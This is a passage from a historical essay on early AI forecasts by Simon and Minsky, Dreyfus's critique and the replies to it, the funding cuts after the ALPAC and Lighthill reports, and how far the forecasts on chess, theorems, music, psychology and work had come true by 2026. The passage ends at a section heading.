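At the 1961 MIT panel, John Pierce asked the more practical question of how long he would have to wait for Minsky's print-reading computer. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) showed that published estimates gave little reason for confidence. In 1957 the machine translation researcher Edwin Reifler expected that within about two years a device would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates he knew of were another five years. By 1963 Anthony Oettinger of Harvard expected machines to read only very uniform material, such as typewritten pages, for the foreseeable future.

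According to Papert, several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale five years later, and the difficulty had been making them cheaper than typists. So if Pierce had been content with clean type, the answer to his question would have been about seven years.

At the same event, Claude Shannon questioned the design of existing computers. He had in mind a new type whose components would share each job, and which would work naturally "in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" rather than through arithmetic on ten-digit numbers.

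A modern neural network fits this description quite well, since its knowledge is spread over an enormous number of connection strengths. But it runs on digital chips that do ordinary arithmetic very fast. Shannon was right about how such a system would be organised, and he had allowed that a digital computer could imitate it, though slowly. Hubert Dreyfus quoted Shannon's remark but was much more doubtful that a digital computer could imitate such a system.

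### What Dreyfus thought programs lacked

Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND. It became the most serious criticism the early field received. He argued that people process information in at least three ways that programs could not copy.

Dreyfus called one of them fringe consciousness. Newell and Simon had published a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, then works out what would follow if he pushed a certain pawn. The working out is a search, much like a program's. But Dreyfus thought the player couldn't have found the rook by going through the possibilities, because Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus argued that an unconscious search with excellent heuristics wouldn't explain it either, because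 such a fast search could have given the player the best move, yet he stopped at the rook and finished the job slowly and consciously. Dreyfus concluded that the whole board affects what stands out, even though the player isn't attending to most of it. In the same way, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a façade because we are dimly aware of the rest of the house.

Another was the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. In one experiment, a person and the General Problem Solver worked on the same logic exercise, and the person went back and corrected an earlier step. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in the program corresponded to this, and suggested giving it "a little continuous hindsight". Dreyfus objected that a program that could not tell which steps mattered would have to recheck all of them every time. Newell, Shaw and Simon had also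 designed a program that planned a proof by ignoring minor changes, such as the order of two symbols. But they had sorted its twelve rules themselves, eight as essential and four as inessential, so the program had not made the distinction.

The last was tolerance of ambiguity. A word gets its meaning partly from its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. Dreyfus thought a computer, which needs definite data, would reason in a circle. People settle a meaning only as precisely as the occasion requires. They also cope with an unlimited range of facts that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its form, but now and then the race depends on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or on a quarrel between the jockey and the owner.

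Dreyfus used these abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | What he expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes solved by trial and error | Success |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | A little progress |
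| Informal activity | Riddles, real translation, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Failure |

### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

According to Dreyfus, the founders had succeeded in the two easy areas and assumed that more of the same work would bring success in the other two. A 1963 anthology had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the Moon. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy. His title refers to the same mistake among alchemists, whose success in getting quicksilver from what looked like dirt kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold by methods that could never do it.

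He had some good evidence of early success that did not lead to further progress. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program quickly proved some school theorems, and in 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but three years later they were not. Bar-Hillel described the same pattern in machine translation. Researchers had solved many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close, but they had solved the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

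The analogy is weak because nobody halfway up can easily tell whether the climb will fall short. Progress would be slow if there were a barrier ahead, but also if the work were merely difficult. Oettinger, who wrote a sympathetic preface to Dreyfus (1972), *What Computers Can't Do*, saw that the dispute was over how to interpret slow progress. Dreyfus took it as a sign of impenetrable barriers, while his opponents considered it a normal part of achieving success.

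In chess, the early approach could be extended until it succeeded. Deep Blue won by counting out far more possible moves than people expected in 1965, although Dreyfus had said this method would fail because it lacked a sense of the whole board. Early work on understanding children's stories was much harder to extend, at least for programs that relied on facts written by hand.

### Papert's reply

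Researchers did not take the paper well. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI at MIT did not dare to be seen having lunch with him, but Weizenbaum made a point of eating with him in public. In the longest reply, a memo marked as a draft and titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of getting almost every fact wrong.

Dreyfus had reported that a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 1960, and had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play the program Mac Hack, which won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. His sentence did only describe those programs, but this was a poor defence of the paper, which used their weakness as evidence that the field was nearing a limit.

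The better parts of the memo are about quantities. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as far as twenty moves ahead, and he used this to explain why checkers was easier than chess. At about seven legal moves per position, there are some 80 quadrillion sequences of twenty moves (7^20), and a computer that examined a million a second would need 2,500 years. Checkers is easier than chess only by degree, so the difference can't support a division between what machines can and can't do. Dreyfus also hadn't asked what a computer a thousand or a million times larger might do. He had drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from "the puny machines of the first decade". Computers have since improved by much more than a factor of a million, and some of the tasks on his list needed nearly all of that improvement.

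Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to think of a method as proof that there was none. One example was the problem that the meaning of words depends on their context, which in turn depends on the words. The equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99 are circular in the same way, since neither number can be found without the other, yet any schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. Programs routinely work with values that are still undecided. Dreyfus had also said that a machine would be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look shorter. Papert answered that some existing vision programs made an error in the same direction.

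People who bet on horse races also overlook factors such as allergies and quarrels. Papert complained that Dreyfus expected superhuman intelligence from the machine and then faulted it for lacking ordinary intelligence.

These replies show that Dreyfus had not proved his case, but not that anyone knew how to write the programs. Solving two equations is much easier for a program than understanding a paragraph, and Papert admitted that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

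Papert was most convincing when he defended Simon's honesty. Dreyfus claimed that Simon had kept quiet about his difficulties and then, in a 1962 article, implied that his chess forecast had nearly come true. The article was about people who used written rules to find winning combinations, not about a chess computer. Four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon published a frank account in which they called the existing chess programs mediocre. But Papert went further and said that the field's leaders could more easily be accused of underestimating their achievements and prospects. He was writing in January 1968, two months after the deadline Simon had set for a computer to become chess champion.

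Papert ended his chapter on machines with a diagnosis of his own. He listed four kinds of barrier to a mildly intelligent robot:

- things that no finite machine can do;
- gaps in theory;
- lack of money, for example for a hundred man-years of programming or a memory of a billion bits;
- lack of talented people.

Dreyfus saw only the first. Papert thought that intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge and operations on it, so he considered money and people the main obstacles. He was right that scale was important, but even Cyc, which took more than ten times his figure of a hundred man-years, never became able to read texts in general. He also dismissed as romantics the people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Researchers now usually start a neural network with random connection strengths and adjust them through training, so on this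 point the romantics were closer to the truth than either Papert or Dreyfus.

### Common sense as a skill

*What Computers Can't Do* gave the criticism a firmer basis. Dreyfus argued that people, because they have bodies and are used to getting about in the world, encounter objects that already make sense together, rather than isolated facts to which they then attach meaning. In later editions he said more simply that common sense is mostly know-how.

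His brother Stuart supplied the argument for this, which Dreyfus summarised in 1992. A beginner at chess follows rules, such as those about material and control of the centre. With experience, the player notices features that depend on the whole position, such as a weak king's side. A grandmaster often just sees the right move. Researchers in symbolic AI assumed that the grandmaster must still be using rules, only faster and without noticing. Dreyfus compared this to assuming that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

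If everyday understanding is like this, a list of facts, however long, is the wrong way to give it to a machine. This was Dreyfus's best insight, and the history of symbolic AI supports it. Programs built on explicit facts and rules did well in narrow fields but never acquired the common sense of a small child. Haigh, a historian of computing, thinks AI's turn towards representing knowledge in the 1970s was partly a response to Dreyfus and other critics. It may have been, although Papert had already called for giving programs far more knowledge in his memo attacking Dreyfus, and Dreyfus thought the new approach repeated the old mistake.

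Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers. In 1965 he wrote that significant developments in the two hard areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only prototype. In his 1972 book he still limited his claim to digital machines, and accepted that someone might build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like ours. But he explained in the introduction that a digital computer can imitate even an analogue computer whose output is a precise mathematical function of its input. His claim could therefore hold only if imitating the brain's parts was impossible in practice. Trained neural networks on digital computers imitate those parts very crudely, yet they now translate, recognise faces and distorted handwriting, and follow stories much harder than the one about Janet and the kite.

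Dreyfus anticipated some of this. By 1992 he welcomed simulated neural networks because their designers gave them examples to learn from instead of rules. He knew that they ran on digital computers, so his objection was now to a kind of program, as it should have been from the start. He called his work since 1965 "a repeatedly revised attempt to justify my intuition".

AlphaZero's network learned to pick out promising moves, which is something like what Dreyfus said chess players do. This is good evidence for his account of skill, but also against his view of what digital computers can do. His emphasis on the body is harder to judge, because language models have learned a lot of common sense without bodies, but from the writing of people who had them.

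### The end of money for machine translation

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its funding. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed the press a computer that translated 49 Russian sentences into English. Its makers had chosen the sentences, and it had a vocabulary of 250 words. The American government wanted to read Soviet science, so it paid for more research. Dreyfus put the total at about $16 million from five agencies over ten years, and later accounts give $20 million.

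By 1964 the sponsors were worried enough to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Pierce, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait, chaired it. The committee reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. According to a textbook account that Muehlhauser quotes, the committee also found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The government then cancelled its support for translation projects.

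Missed promises about translation clearly contributed to this, but they came mostly from linguists and engineers in a separate field, not from Simon or Minsky. Several of them had lost hope before the committee met. Oettinger had called the outlook grim in 1963, and his laboratory at Harvard had dropped its work on Russian. The committee could also compare machine translation with the work and price of human translators, a simple test that isn't possible for a forecast of general intelligence.

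### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, which paid for most university science in Britain, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge and an expert on fluid flow. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Council published his survey with several replies as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*.

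Lighthill divided AI into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. He thought both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, though less than people had expected. Category B was meant to be the bridge between them, and its main activity was building robots. He used "robot" to mean a device that mimics human abilities without replacing people at any useful task.

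His conclusion depended heavily on this definition. If work in category B is by definition neither useful nor about the brain, its only possible value is what it contributes to the other two categories, and Lighthill judged that it had contributed little. He argued that without a bridge between automation and brain studies, AI was not a single subject, and the Council could fund automation as engineering and brain studies as biology.

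McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, replied that Lighthill's three categories left out the main purpose of AI. He said that AI studies the structure of problems and of the information needed to solve them, regardless of who or what solves them. A chess player, for example, has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors. This is a good reply because it describes a science with its own question, which Lighthill's categories had excluded before he examined its results.

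Lighthill also argued that the combinatorial explosion would overwhelm programs on real problems, even if they worked on toy ones. McCarthy answered that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is by definition a way of reducing it. Both were right, but Lighthill's point mattered more in 1973, because researchers had worked on the explosion for fifteen years and their general methods still failed on large problems. McCarthy conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about what such methods could do.

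More importantly, McCarthy admitted in his review that every so often someone invents a general scheme and believes it can solve any problem once it has the necessary knowledge. He gave the General Problem Solver as an example, and said that belief in it had led to published predictions with dates. He wrote that its inventors "were mistaken", and wished that such people would express their hopes more cautiously. Lighthill was also disappointed that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur, and McCarthy replied that he stood to lose £250 if they were no better by 1978. He had made the bet with the Scottish chess master David Levy, and he lost it.

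Donald Michie had more to lose, since he ran the Edinburgh laboratory. He answered Lighthill in the same volume and again that June, when he, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill on BBC television. Michie's strongest evidence was Freddy, a robot that used a camera to find the parts of a toy car in a heap and then assembled them. Freddy was a real achievement with obvious uses in factories, which made it awkward for Lighthill's definition of a robot. But it handled a few known parts on a table, so it could not show that its methods would work in a less orderly setting.

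The report did lasting damage to AI research in Britain. The introduction to the online edition describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among the academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the government ended its support for AI at all but two universities, though other histories count three. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million British plan for computing research that responded to a similar one in Japan.

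Disappointment was only part of the Council's motive. Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Edinburgh had also been pressing for an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. An author chosen for that purpose is not very independent, though his criticisms could still be correct.

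### DARPA changes its rules

American AI depended on a single funder, ARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. Haigh notes that ARPA gave the money to well-connected groups without competitive review or any promise of particular results. This generosity ended for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, Congress became uneasy about the military's influence on universities, and the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required the Defense Department to show that its research had a direct military purpose. According to Haigh, an explicit ban on ARPA funding work without such a purpose came in 1973. The agency also added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA.

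AI researchers now had to promise something the military could use. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme to build machines that understood speech, and Simon's university, Carnegie Mellon, was among the contractors. In 1976 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system called Harpy, which came closer than any other to the programme's targets. That is hard to reconcile with a popular account that DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974 because it felt cheated by a Carnegie Mellon system that recognised sentences only if the words came in certain orders. It is safer to say that DARPA was disappointed and did not pay for a successor to the programme.

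There is some direct evidence that broken promises mattered. Moravec told the historian Daniel Crevier that people at DARPA spoke of teaching certain researchers a lesson by cutting their contracts, worth $2 million a year, to almost nothing. Moravec, then a student, was reporting what he had heard, but his story fits what he said about the laboratories' exaggerated proposals.

### Was there a winter?

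Many histories call the years from about 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. The term "AI winter" dates from 1984 and means a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after expectations are disappointed.

Interest in AI kept growing. When the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978 it had 3,500. The society's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and Haigh calculates that one member in eleven had joined the AI group by 1978. The field's international conference, which could trace its origins to ten people at Dartmouth, had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977.

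These membership figures don't measure research budgets. The best source on those is Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of AI. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he called the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He wrote that basic research had difficulties after the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report, but that the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as diagnosing an infection. Haigh, in a later column for Communications of the ACM, places the real winter after the collapse of the expert-systems boom in the 1980s.

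Nilsson's history may be slightly too positive about the mid-1970s, because expert systems did well mostly at the end of the decade he describes. Still, the evidence is against a general AI winter. British AI and machine translation in the United States did go through winters. A few famous American laboratories also had several lean years, and because their members wrote most of the memoirs, people came to treat their experience as the history of the whole field.

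Of these cuts, the missed predictions best explain those in Britain. Lighthill noted that in 1972 scientists were still writing to him to predict an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000, and he thought it wise to compare earlier predictions with what had followed. But even in Britain, the Council seems to have wanted to close Michie's laboratory before it asked for an opinion. The dates Simon and Minsky predicted had almost nothing to do with the end of translation research.

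The main cause at DARPA was a law that also applied to physics and mathematics. A computer chess champion in 1967 would not have exempted anyone from that law, though it would have made an AI laboratory much easier to defend.

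## When did the predicted achievements arrive?

The chess prediction came true in May 1997, almost thirty years late. The other predictions are harder to date because their wording is looser. Some came true decades ago if they are read generously, but a strict reading leaves some still unfulfilled.

### An important new theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, settled a famous question from 1852 by proving that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. Their program then checked, in more than a thousand hours of computing, that a map containing any of these arrangements could not be the smallest.

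Nobody could have done the checking by hand, but people had devised the strategy and most of the list. The computer therefore helped to prove an important theorem but did not discover the proof. Appel and Haken recalled, however, that their program began to surprise them by combining the tricks they had given it more cleverly than they would have.

The next candidate is more clearly a machine's discovery, but its importance is doubtful. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The logician Alfred Tarski and his students could not settle the question. In October 1996 EQP, a program that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, proved that the equations are enough, after about eight days of searching. Steve Winker had already made the problem easier by showing that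 it would be enough to derive any one of several simpler conditions, but nobody specified the steps of the proof. The problem was a well-known puzzle, though little other mathematics depended on it. A generous judge could accept the result as the theorem Simon predicted, which would make it 29 years late.

The results of 2026 meet the prediction without a generous reading. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture made in 1946 by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat sheet. A row of points with unit spacing gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*.

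A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, a point has neighbours at distance 1 five steps along the grid, and also three steps across and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points then have 12 such neighbours, which makes about 6*n* pairs. Even finer grids give more, but the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

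The model found such arrangements. For infinitely many values of *n*, they have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs of points one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. A grid point can be written as *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1, and each number of this form with length 1 gives a step to a neighbour one unit away. The model replaced this number system with larger and larger ones that contain far more numbers of length 1, and used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist.

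Simon had predicted that a computer would "discover and prove" a theorem, and the model did both. People posed the question but expected the opposite answer, so the model had to discover the correct answer before proving it. The model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), it produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then helped only with the presentation. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote that paper, said he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

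Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample. He had at first mistakenly thought that it had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. A counterexample alarmed him less because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. His co-author Thomas Bloom noted that a person would have needed an unlikely combination of qualities to find this one: enough interest to spend a long time on the problem, a willingness to assume Erdős was wrong, faith that the old grid would generalise, and a good knowledge of a distant branch of number theory.

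Within five months, luck had become a poor explanation. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) had described the best AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems.

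### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

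Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled and that the statement it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and had run the proof through several independently written checking programs. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reported the same result from his own check on computers at the University of Waterloo.

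This theorem is undisputedly important, but it fits Simon's wording less well than the unit distance result does. Riemann had stated it 167 years earlier and most mathematicians already believed it, so only the proof remained to be discovered, and a person helped discover that. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a comparison between these months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just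 Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

Another complaint is that the proof explains nothing. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, takes 265 pages to reduce the hypothesis to 13 unproved statements, and relies on the Lean code to prove them. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof "doesn't answer". This is a serious complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians, but it doesn't count against Simon's prediction, which was only of a theorem and a proof.

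Mathematicians also disagree about who should get the credit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a declaration, signed by thousands of them since June 2026, that credit belongs to people, not automated systems. Anthropic nevertheless names Claude as the author of some papers, while OpenAI names only the company. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, recounts that in the 1950s Newell and Simon listed a program, the Logic Theorist, as co-author of a paper for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, which rejected it.

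Simon's prediction is met if someone can give a machine an important open question and get back the answer with a proof. This had happened by May 2026, more than 58 years after his deadline.

### Music that critics value

When Simon made his prediction about music, he already knew that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson had used the ILLIAC computer to write the *Illiac Suite* for string quartet. For much of it, the program generated notes at random and threw out any that broke the rules of a chosen style, including rules of sixteenth-century counterpoint. Simon called the ILLIAC's music "aesthetically interesting" in the same talk, so he must have meant something better when he predicted music of "considerable aesthetic value".

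David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, came much closer. In the 1980s he began writing a program that cut a composer's works into fragments, recorded each fragment's role in its phrase, and recombined the fragments into new pieces that followed the same patterns. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach and two imitations, one by Cope's program and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The listeners thought that Bach had written the program's piece and that the program had written Larson's.

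This was remarkable imitation, but mistaking a piece for Bach's is not the same as judging how good it is. Much of what the audience admired was Bach's own work, since the fragments were his, and Cope chose which of the program's many pieces to present.

Two pieces of evidence from November 2025 have similar limits, since neither involved critics. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by the streaming service Deezer, 97% failed to tell which of the songs they heard were entirely AI-made. The same month, "Walk My Walk", a song by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, reached the top of an American chart of country downloads. This shows that some people will pay for the song, although a few thousand sales are enough to lead a chart that small.

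"Accepted by critics" most naturally means that several professional critics, knowing that a computer wrote a piece, judge it to be of real value and not just clever for a machine. A blind test would be fairer to the computer, because the psychologist Daniel Shank and colleagues found in 2023 that people like music less when they believe an AI composed it. But a critic who praises a piece and then withdraws the praise on learning its origin has not clearly accepted it. It is also unclear who wrote the music when a person types a description, generates fifty versions and keeps one.

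On a generous reading, the Oregon concert fulfilled Simon's prediction thirty years late. But the more natural reading is that it remains unfulfilled, since it is hard to point to any computer-written work whose value critics generally accept. The obstacle may by now have more to do with the critics than the music, but Simon's prediction required their acceptance.

### Theories of psychology as programs

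Psychologists were slow to take up computers. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was as friendly to Simon's ideas as anywhere, and its co-founder George Miller was among their best-known supporters. Yet according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, the center was running no simulations of thinking in 1969, two years after the deadline. In the mid-1960s its computer was in use for 83 hours in an average week, 56 of which went on debugging and maintenance. Simon later agreed that his approach had been held back because computers were unfamiliar and unavailable. Even at his own university, most of the younger psychologists he tried to recruit "felt pushed" and stayed with the older methods.

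By about 1980, cheap personal computers had reached laboratories, and many psychologists who studied memory, attention and reasoning wrote about storing, retrieving and processing information. Simon's prediction allowed for "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", and the claim that short-term memory holds only a few items before they are lost could count as one. On this reading, the prediction came true for cognitive psychology about 13 years late.

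However, the full prediction covered most theories in psychology, and many theories of personality, social behaviour and mental illness have never resembled computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein judge the prediction unfulfilled, which seems right.

Some psychologists wrote their theories as computer programs, as Simon wanted. Newell spent his last decade on Soar, a program meant to model all of thinking with a single set of mechanisms. John Anderson, also at Carnegie Mellon, developed ACT-R, in which each memory has a level of activation that rises whenever the program uses the memory and fades between uses. ACT-R uses this level to predict how long a person will take to recall a fact and how often they will fail, and an experimenter can compare the predictions with real people's results. Simon thought such programs were theories just as much as the differential equations of physics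 are.

Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, raises the question of whether any program that predicts behaviour counts as a theory. They further trained a Meta language model on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than specialised psychological models did.

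Critics replied that Centaur predicts human behavior without working the way a human mind does. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test. A person manages about seven, a limit that Simon had relied on in his account of the mind. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the questions in some experiments with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur often still gave the correct answers to the original questions. Even without these failures, it would be hard to call Centaur a theory in Simon's sense, because he wanted a program whose steps matched the steps of a person's thinking, and nobody can read such steps from Centaur's 70 billion connection strengths.

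### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's 1960 prediction covered all work, both manual and mental. No collection of machines could do all of it by 1980, and none can as of December 2026. Minsky's 1967 prediction covered only intellect and has come closer to being true.

Office work is the easiest to measure. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or planning a patient's care, from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals set the tasks, and others compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half the comparisons. Three months later GPT-5.2 did so in 71%.

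The results were very different when AI agents were tested on whole projects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 freelance jobs that people had done remotely, including architectural drawings, animations and small video games. In October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. GDPval tasks came with the necessary documents and required one well-defined product. The freelance jobs took longer, involved several kinds of file and often required the worker to look at the result and notice what was wrong with it.

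These scores are more than a year old, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, so both figures now greatly understate what machines can do. The gap between them still suggests that a machine can match experts on most separate tasks before it can take over a job. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that skill in mathematics and coding doesn't carry over very far, so models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

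Physical work is further behind. In a 2025 competition organised at Stanford, teams programmed a simulated robot to do 50 household chores, and the winners earned 26% of the available marks. Real houses are harder than simulated ones. Robots weld cars and move boxes in warehouses, but none can do the whole job of a plumber, a roofer or a nurse. In 1960, Simon correctly expected people to keep their advantage longest in rough surroundings and in work that needs flexible hands.

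Minsky wrote that "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm within a generation. If machines only have to do useful work in a compartment for it to qualify, the prediction had come true by about 2023, roughly 26 years after the latest date a generation allows. By then, general-purpose chatbots could translate, summarise, write programs and answer examination questions in law and medicine. If machines have to match capable professionals, mathematics now qualifies and so does much of programming, but the freelance test and Williams's wedding are reasons to doubt that only a few compartments remain outside. The prediction looks close to true by this stricter standard in late 2026, though nobody has measured all of intellect.

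Simon's undated claim that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind has a similar status. In 2020, Conversable Economist described this as still a considerable way off. Six years later, a single model can make a serious attempt at nearly any problem that can be put into words or pictures. Machines can now handle the same range of intellectual problems as people, though not always well.

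### "A highly successful exercise in futurology"

On 24 September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published his chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon 1998). Simon gave the reference and said he regarded the four predictions of 1957 as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that in an equivalent position he would make them again, "and for the same reasons", adding in brackets, "Some people never seem to learn."

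The table compares his verdict with the dates. It also includes the forecasts of 1960 and 1967, which he was not defending. Each delay is the difference between two calendar years.

| Prediction | Deadline | Generous reading | Years late | Strict reading | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | 30 | A program passes the highest human rating, 2006 | 39 |
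| Important new theorem | 1967 | EQP settles Robbins's question, 1996 | 29 | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's conjecture, 2026 | 59 |
| Music that critics value | 1967 | Cope's program passes for Bach, 1997 | 30 | No clear case | 59 so far |
| Most psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Cognitive psychologists adopt the language of computing, about 1980 | 13 | Not yet | 59 so far |
| Any work a person can do (Simon) | 1980 | Not yet | 46 so far | Not yet | 46 so far |
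| Few compartments of intellect left (Minsky) | 1997 at the latest | General-purpose chatbots, about 2023 | 26 | Close in 2026 | at least 29 |

Simon was writing at the best time in forty years to defend his predictions. The Robbins proof, Deep Blue's victory and the Oregon concert had all happened within the previous two years, and psychologists had been talking about information processing for two decades. A generous reader who ignored the dates could have counted all four predictions as fulfilled.

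But Simon had given each of them only ten years, and chess took forty. The deadline made his prediction testable, since a claim that a computer will some day be chess champion can never be proved wrong. Although he was wrong about the timing, he was much closer to the truth than people who thought a digital computer could never do such things.

His claim that he would do it again "for the same reasons" is harder to accept. The reasons he gave in 1957 were a few successful programs and the speed of research. Those reasons were defensible then, when nobody knew how well such programs would work on larger problems. But by 1998 he had seen that the same kind of evidence could lead to a date that was thirty years off, so he should at least have widened his range of dates.

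## How did the failed predictions affect later forecasts?

Simon was still willing to repeat his predictions in 1998, but most AI researchers had stopped giving dates a quarter of a century earlier. Muehlhauser examined a collection of published forecasts and found only three between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for machines matching people, two of them by Moravec.

### Caution after 1973

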